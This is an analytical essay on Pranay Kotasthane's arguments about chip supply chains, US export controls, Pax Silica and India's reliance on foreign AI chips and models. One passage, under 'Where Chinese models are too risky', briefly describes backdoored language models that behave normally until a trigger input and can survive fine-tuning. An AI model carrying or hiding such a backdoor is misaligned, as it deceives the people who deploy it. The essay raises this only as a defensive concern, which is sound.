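Kotasthane argues that no country can build the whole chip industry at home, so he considers what a group of friendly countries needs to have between them. On Brookings' November 2023 podcast *India’s technology competition with China*, he said that the partners should together be present across the whole supply chain, and that no adversary should completely dominate any segment of it. A country whose partnerships meet both conditions does not need to have every part of the industry at home.

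Kotasthane's 2021 paper contains an earlier form of the test, which also required the partners to have enough expertise to outpace China and, if relations worsened, "even constrain its access" to chip technology. The podcast version drops the aim of constraining China. It tests only whether the partners are secure, so a group could pass it while selling China everything it wanted.

The 2021 paper applied this thinking to the Quad, the grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the United States. Kotasthane proposed that the four countries pool money for chip factories, including factories for older nodes of 28 nanometres and above, which cars and telecoms equipment would still need. He also proposed that they develop open standards together, give each other's companies cheaper access to design software and harmonise their export controls. He argued for pooling mostly because of cost. TSMC's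 planned factory in Arizona was to cost $12 billion and make 5-nanometre chips from 2024, by which time 5 nanometres would no longer be the leading edge. A government that wanted to stay at the leading edge alone would have to spend a similar amount every few years.

The figures in the paper make it possible to run the test segment by segment.

| Segment | What the Quad had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
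| Chip design | 62 per cent of the revenue of firms that design chips but own no factory (US, 2018); a large engineering workforce (India) | Little |
| Design software | The three main suppliers (US) | Little |
| Materials | Wafers, etching gas and light-sensitive chemicals (Japan); mineral deposits (Australia) | Little |
| Factory equipment | Three of the five largest makers (US); further suppliers in Japan | EUV lithography (Netherlands) |
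| Advanced manufacturing | No factories at the leading edge | Taiwan and South Korea |
| Assembly and testing | Some experience in assembling electronics (India) | Taiwan, with 54 per cent of the outsourced market in 2018 |

The Quad fails the first condition, most obviously in manufacturing. Kotasthane recognised this and suggested bringing in Taiwan and South Korea later, in what his colleague Nitin Pai calls expanding "bubbles of trust". He also wanted to work with the European Union on research and design standards. He offered no specific remedy for the missing lithography, although the same paper names the Dutch company ASML as the world's only supplier of EUV machines. The "Chip 4" grouping of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which Kotasthane mentions on the podcast, would close the manufacturing gap but still lack EUV, so any group that meets the condition has to include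 the Netherlands.

The second condition looked easy to meet in 2021. In Scroll's interview that year, *Pranay Kotasthane makes the case for the Quad*, he said he didn't think China controlled any important lever in chips that could stop the four Quad countries. Later events have weakened that view. China has since restricted exports of a range of critical minerals. In 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of chips far simpler than advanced GPUs. Beijing retaliated, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda plants in Mexico, as CSIS recounts.

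Kotasthane sets a high bar, counting a segment only if an adversary dominates it "completely and entirely". He holds that many chips are not strategic and that not every dependency is a vulnerability. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, the other guest on the Brookings podcast, disagreed, saying that Beijing had shown it could weaponise all sorts of flows. The Nexperia episode supports Ray's view, because China stopped a car factory on another continent without having anything close to total control.

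### What became of the Quad proposal

In September 2021 the Quad's leaders announced a semiconductor supply chain initiative, which was to begin by mapping who makes what. They did not adopt the plan for jointly funded factories. Kotasthane welcomed the initiative as a change of mindset, and two years later he was still pleased with it but said there was "a lot more to be done".

In January 2023, the United States and India launched a bilateral initiative on critical and emerging technology. In *High-Technology Geopolitics in the Post-Pandemic World*, Kotasthane (2023) remarked that it was unusual for national security advisers to be discussing "innovation bridges". India later joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply chain grouping, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) still lists export controls among the unresolved problems between the two countries, along with the lack of a clear economic case for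 working together on chips.

Kotasthane chose the Quad for political reasons. He told Scroll that it was the only group ready to commit money and confront China, and that the Europeans were "still thinking internally". Within two years, the Netherlands had restricted exports by its most valuable technology company, while the Quad as a group had imposed no chip controls. For export controls, making the machines mattered more than having clear political motives. But his proposal was mainly about expanding supply, and four countries take much longer to agree on where to build a factory than one country takes to agree to withhold a machine.

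### The exception for lithography

By April 2026 Kotasthane had lost faith in denying China chips, but he writes that restricting "top-end lithography machines might still make limited strategic sense". He says this in the summary of his brief and does not develop it. The closest he comes to giving a reason is his observation that SMIC is stuck at 7 nanometres because it has no EUV machines.

There are good reasons to treat chips and chipmaking machines differently. Smugglers can move whole servers full of chips, and a Chinese company can rent chips abroad. An EUV machine is enormous, comes from one company and needs that company's engineers to keep it running, so it is very hard to divert in secret. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within years, while a machine keeps producing new ones. If China can buy good American chips but not the tools to make its own, it also has less reason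 and less ability to replace them, at least if Beijing lets the purchases through.

Kotasthane's objection to chip controls also applies to controls on chipmaking machines. He argues that denying China a technology sets off a self-sustaining effort to replace it, and China is developing its own EUV technology for that reason. He could answer that copying a lithography machine takes far longer than catching up in AI models, which the slow progress of Chinese toolmakers supports. But then the case against controls depends on how fast China can develop substitutes, and the brief gives no estimate of that for either chips or machines.

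How far Kotasthane agrees with the MATCH Act also depends on which machines he counts as the "top end". If he means only EUV, the Dutch ban of 2019 already does what he wants, and the Act goes well beyond it. If he also means immersion DUV, he is closer to the bill's sponsors than the rest of his brief suggests.

On either reading, Kotasthane would keep the part of the policy that Washington is least able to run alone. He does not draw this conclusion himself, but it follows from where the machines are made. The United States could drop its chip controls on its own, but the limits on lithography last only as long as the Dutch government keeps refusing licences or Washington is willing to coerce an ally. The MATCH Act would take the coercive course, and the Dutch government and parliament already oppose it.

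## What the contest means for India's access and policy

India has no company like ASML to bargain with, and its AI runs largely on American chips, so it has to live with rules that Washington writes mainly with China in mind. Of these, the AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, threatened India most directly.

### The AI Diffusion rule and the cap on India

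The rule divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 trusted allies, including Britain and Japan, could buy advanced AI chips freely. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could not buy them. India was in the middle tier, with a basic allowance equivalent to 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips in total from 2025 to 2027.

India could get more than the basic allowance of 50,000, according to *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, by two of Kotasthane's colleagues, Sahu and Rao (2025). The allowance would double to 100,000 if India reached an agreement with the US government. An Indian company could also import up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence for work such as drug discovery. A company with a special authorisation could build up a separate stock of 320,000 by 2027, more than six times India's basic allowance. At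 the time, the government's IndiaAI Mission was planning 10,000 to 18,000 GPUs nationwide.

The special authorisation required a company to meet American federal cybersecurity standards and keep its supply chain independent of China. Sahu and Rao expected Washington to want assurances from New Delhi as well.

Kotasthane said the rule "does not seem to be a big deal" overall, according to Takshashila Institution's *Pranay Kotasthane quoted in The Hindu*. He thought the "bigger story" was that India was outside the group of trusted allies, probably because of chips leaking to Russia. In Takshashila Institution's *Pranay Kotasthane quoted in MediaNama*, he expected small orders from start-ups to go through easily and large data centres to need authorisation.

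An executive at an American chip company told the Carnegie Endowment that India would soon exceed the 50,000 cap. The rule counted processing power, so India would reach the limit with about 17,000 next-generation GPUs. A separate limit, which stopped American cloud companies from placing more than 7 per cent of their capacity in any one such country, could also restrict their plans in India. The executive's industry stood to lose sales, but the point about cloud companies is fair, because Sahu and Rao compared the limits only with the Indian government's own demand.

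The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, just before it was due to take effect. Kotasthane welcomed this in the Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*, which he wrote with Bharath Reddy, Rijesh Panicker and Ashwin Prasad. They thought India could have bought all the chips it wanted for the next few years even under the rule, but worried that multinationals would move advanced work, and the engineers who do it, from India to first-tier countries. They also objected that Washington was using one instrument for too many purposes, from keeping its lead in AI to helping American exporters.

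By April 2026 Kotasthane's emphasis had changed. In his brief he cites the 50,000 cap as evidence that American access is unreliable but leaves out the ways around it. By his earlier account, the cap would not have caused a shortage. The cap is better evidence that US policy is volatile, since Washington issued a three-year plan for India's chip supply and dropped it within four months.

The November 2026 rule is less strict on India, which is not among the five countries that now need licences because of the risk of diversion. But the limits on serving Chinese companies apply to Indian data centres too, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion.

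### India as a "consumer-integrator"

Kotasthane calls India a "consumer-integrator" in AI, meaning it takes chips and models made elsewhere and builds them into data centres, applications and services. He bases this description on a review of each layer in Huang's "five-layer cake" model of AI.

India is weak in energy and infrastructure. Its electricity use per person is among the lowest of the major economies, so it cannot make up for worse chips by running more of them, as Chinese firms did. Kotasthane puts India's data-centre capacity at 1.5 gigawatts, an order of magnitude below that of China or the United States. SemiAnalysis estimates that in China, restricted Nvidia chips alone draw more than that. India's heat also makes cooling harder, and problems with land and construction delay new sites.

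India's position in the chip layer is more mixed. Nearly all of the world's 25 largest "fabless" companies, which design chips but own no factory, have a design centre in India. In the Takshashila Institution's April interview *Investigating the Potential of Pax Silica* (2026), Kotasthane says that India has about 20 per cent of the world's chip design engineers, and that 30,000 engineers there design nearly 3,000 chips a year. But most of the designs belong to foreign companies. He cites an official estimate that India's own chip design companies together earned less than 1.5 billion rupees a year. Eight assembly and testing plants and one commercial silicon factory were still under construction.

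India has made a start on AI models. In March 2026, Sarvam AI released a 105-billion-parameter model that it had trained from scratch with a focus on the ten most-spoken Indian languages. DeepSeek's V4 has about 15 times as many parameters.

Kotasthane considers applications India's strongest layer, because its IT services companies have spent three decades fitting software into other companies' operations. He expects a growing share of AI's economic value to come from this kind of work. That may be optimistic, since AI models increasingly customise and connect software themselves. He does not discuss what this would mean for the services companies.

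Some Indians also think starting with applications aims too low. In *Build, Not Buy*, Bhandari (2026) wants India to ask what the world needs, instead of what it can build on someone else's infrastructure. In Business Today's *India’s ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026), Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, compares India's position to the colonial cotton trade, when India exported raw cotton and imported cloth. Now, he said, it exports data and imports intelligence. Raghavan has a commercial interest in selling an Indian model, but Kotasthane shares part of the concern. He distinguishes between having access to a technology and owning it. Indian engineers have plenty of access to CUDA, and their skill with it gets them work anywhere in the world. But Nvidia owns CUDA, so India's AI software is tied to Nvidia's chips.

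India owns Sarvam's model, but according to *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026), the country's processing power comes from Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and Google's AI chips.

Indian customers abruptly lost access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. The US government had ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using them, and on 12 June Anthropic disabled them for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Days earlier, The Wire noted, reports had listed India as one of a select group of countries with access to Anthropic's cybersecurity model. India was Anthropic's second-largest market, and the Indian services company TCS had a deal covering 50,000 employees, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 AI Models Globally*. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding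 and said it was working to restore access.

The order is much better evidence of unreliable access than the Diffusion cap, because it took effect and reached paying customers. It also concerned models, the layer where Kotasthane thinks India has the most choice. It would not have affected a company running an open-weight model on its own servers.

### The case for rival suppliers

India cannot build all five layers itself in the foreseeable future, so Kotasthane wants it to have several suppliers. A supplier without competitors has little reason to offer reliable access on reasonable terms. He advises India to be cautious about endorsing the American policy of denial, because if it succeeded, India would be more dependent on a single supplier.

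Kotasthane does not want India to buy Chinese AI chips, but he wants it to keep access to Chinese open-weight models. India has kept Huawei out of its 5G networks, and he considers it too risky to depend on a geopolitical rival for hardware. But an Indian company can download a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen series, run it on Nvidia GPUs and train it further on its own data. It needs no Chinese hardware or continuing permission from China to do this. Kotasthane calls such models "inputs" to India's AI ambitions and wants India to resist joining any coalition that would restrict their release.

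CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* described a similar incentive as a problem for Washington. It warned that the caps would push second-tier countries towards open-source AI, with China as the leader.

Competition helps a buyer only if the buyer can switch. Chinese models give India a real alternative to American ones, but Chinese chips don't, because India has ruled them out. Those chips can put pressure on Nvidia only indirectly, by competing for customers elsewhere. Kotasthane goes too far when he writes that India can use Chinese open models without depending on "America's goodwill", since it still needs American chips to run them.

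In Kotasthane's causal diagram, India gets open models whether China builds on American technology or on its own, but the health of the American chip industry depends on which path China takes. He expects weakened American suppliers to have less commercial incentive to offer India reliable terms. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that competition makes suppliers more accommodating, since a company that has lost its Chinese customers would normally want its Indian ones more.

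The diagram also assumes that Chinese companies will keep publishing their models. Kotasthane gives a reason to doubt this in RSJ's *#342 Quick-fire* (2026), an edition of the newsletter the two write together. He reports that China's economic planning agency blocked Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus and banned two of its founders from travelling abroad. He takes this as a sign that Chinese AI firms are now "national assets". A government that sees them this way might well stop them from giving away their best models, though Kotasthane does not draw that conclusion. Moonshot was still publishing in July, when it released Kimi K3. If Chinese companies stopped, India could keep using the models it had already downloaded, but these would soon be out of date.

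### Where Chinese models are too risky

Kotasthane makes an exception for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure. For most business uses, he thinks fine-tuning can override a Chinese model's censorship and correct bad behaviour. But nobody can check afterwards what data the model was originally trained on. A developer could also have planted a backdoor that lets the model behave normally until it receives a particular input. He cites research in which some backdoors survived fine-tuning, and considers this an "instant disqualifier" wherever an adversary may have had access to the training.

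For these uses he recommends fine-tuning "reliable" open models and running them on infrastructure that India controls. He cites Sarvam's model as proof that this is workable, but it is weak evidence because Sarvam trained the model from scratch, as he says earlier in the brief. If fine-tuning cannot remove a backdoor, India needs either an open model from a developer it trusts or one it has trained itself, and training a model takes much more work than fine-tuning one.

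Kotasthane is less careful in the newsletter version, where he writes that India's legitimate security concern "is about hardware, not about models". This contradicts his own point about backdoors.

### The 2023 position and Ray's objection

In November 2023 Kotasthane sounded more firmly on the American side, saying on the Brookings podcast that "India wants the U.S. to win that tech competition". He explained that Indians were more comfortable with the values that came with Silicon Valley's money than with those from Beijing, and that China was a strategic adversary while the United States was not. In the 2026 brief he still does not want China to dominate, but he sees no benefit for India in access that depends on "the policy mood of the US administration".

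He has changed his mind less than these statements suggest. In 2023 he already wanted India to work with Chinese companies, including in chips, just as China had built its strength by working with American ones. He still prefers American technology, but he now trusts Washington less, and a complete American victory would leave India with no alternative.

Trisha Ray was less sure in 2023 that the contest would be good for India, and quoted a Korean saying about a shrimp whose back breaks when whales fight. But Ray also trusted Chinese suppliers less than Kotasthane did. By Ray's figures, India imported $5.38 billion of chips in 2021, of which $4.25 billion, or 79 per cent, came from China.

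Kotasthane responded to this kind of worry by arguing that China could hardly put a backdoor only into the chips bound for India without someone noticing. That may be a good answer to the fear of spying, but Ray also worried that Beijing would cut off supplies, which it could do without a backdoor. Ray wanted India to ask, for each technology, what it could do if China ended cooperation.

By that test, open-weight models are among the safer things to take from China, because Beijing cannot recall a model that India has already downloaded. Ordinary components are riskier, as Honda found when it ran short of Nexperia's chips. After the events of June 2026, India has reason to apply the same test to American AI services.

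### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. India was missing from the first summit. In the Takshashila Institution's *Pax Silica Minus India* (2025), Kotasthane argued that this mattered little because so much chip design already took place in India. He guessed that a tariff dispute explained India's absence and predicted that India would join later, as it had with an earlier US-led minerals partnership.

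In January, after the US ambassador had invited India to join Pax Silica, Kotasthane and Tannmay Kumarr Baid argued in *Inside the Tent*, published in India's World, that the grouping could not exclude a country that did so much chip design. India signed on 20 February (Roy 2026, *India joins U.S. 'Pax Silica' semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*), fulfilling the prediction in about two months.

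Kotasthane also wrote the Takshashila Institution's February post *India Formally Joins the Pax Silica*, judging by Arab News' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI* (2026), which attributes the same answers to him. He hoped membership would bring preferential access to compute, models and markets, and a say in the rules. ISAS (2026), a South Asian studies institute in Singapore, called India's entry an important turning point after a year of friction over tariffs. Kotasthane was more reserved in his April interview, complaining that Taiwan was absent and that the plans contained little "executable policy".

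Rami Niranjan Desai, an Indian columnist, warned in ThePrint's *Joining Pax Silica is not all positives for India* (2026) that India could remain confined to packaging and assembling chips. Desai also feared that Pax Silica might impose export controls that would damage India's relations with countries outside it. The second fear is reasonable, because Kotasthane says in the April interview that members need to align their export controls. That could commit India to the policy he advises it not to endorse. By July, Desai was describing India's entry as a decisive shift from "cautious equidistance" towards alignment, in *India Must Remain Strategically Autonomous in the Pax Silica Framework* (2026).

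A columnist in The Asian Age asked whose law would govern Indian data if Pax Silica members began to pool it, but found no evidence so far that Pax Silica overrides national data laws.

Mittal (2026), in *The Unresolved Challenges in U.S.–India Semiconductor Cooperation*, reports that BIS is short of resources and appears to be slower with routine licences for partners such as India. Some on the American side also worry that India could become a second China, acquiring technology and then competing with its supplier. Mittal suggests that the two governments consider vetting trusted companies in advance, so that those companies would not need a licence for every transaction.

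### Kotasthane's recommendations

Kotasthane wants India to use Pax Silica to negotiate guaranteed access to compute, including cloud capacity and models on predictable terms. His diagram shows such guarantees reducing India's dependence on a single provider, but the chips would still come from American companies, so the guarantees would make that dependence safer without reducing it. Bhandari similarly wants Washington to promise not to arbitrarily withdraw technology India has adopted. Such promises would be hard to get because the June order cited national security, and governments are reluctant to give up their right to act on it.

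His second recommendation is to fund software that works across different makers' GPUs. AI developers mostly write their programs in a framework such as PyTorch, which relies on CUDA to run them on Nvidia hardware. "GPU-agnostic middleware" sits between the framework and the chip and translates programs for whichever chip is available. Kotasthane mentions Apache's TVM and Microsoft's ONNX Runtime as examples. He expects the cost to be modest compared with subsidies for chip factories.

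Kotasthane complains that CUDA makes India dependent on one company's plans and one government's export policies. Middleware would make it easier for India to leave Nvidia, but at present the main alternatives, such as AMD's GPUs and Google's chips, are also American. It would reduce India's dependence on US export policy only once India has good chips from a non-American source. He also wants support for Indian chip designs, but in the May 2025 article he and his colleagues thought India was highly unlikely to develop its own AI chips quickly.

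The third recommendation is to use a mix of models. India would use American proprietary models where they are best and Chinese open-weight models where they are useful, and build its own where it cannot accept relying on foreign ones. If one supplier withdraws, users can move to another. This is the most convincing of his proposals, because the alternatives already exist and the June suspension showed why they are needed. But a company can switch quickly only if it has already tested the replacement, and for the most demanding work it may have to accept a model some months behind the best.

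Finally, he wants Indian industry and public services to adopt AI faster, because he thinks India's main economic opportunity is in applications. But adoption alone does not reduce dependence, since it increases demand for imported chips and, in many cases, foreign models. Kotasthane hopes that strength in applications will give India leverage over its suppliers. A large market gives a company like Anthropic a reason to treat Indian customers well, but it did not protect them in June, because the US government made the decision to cut them off.
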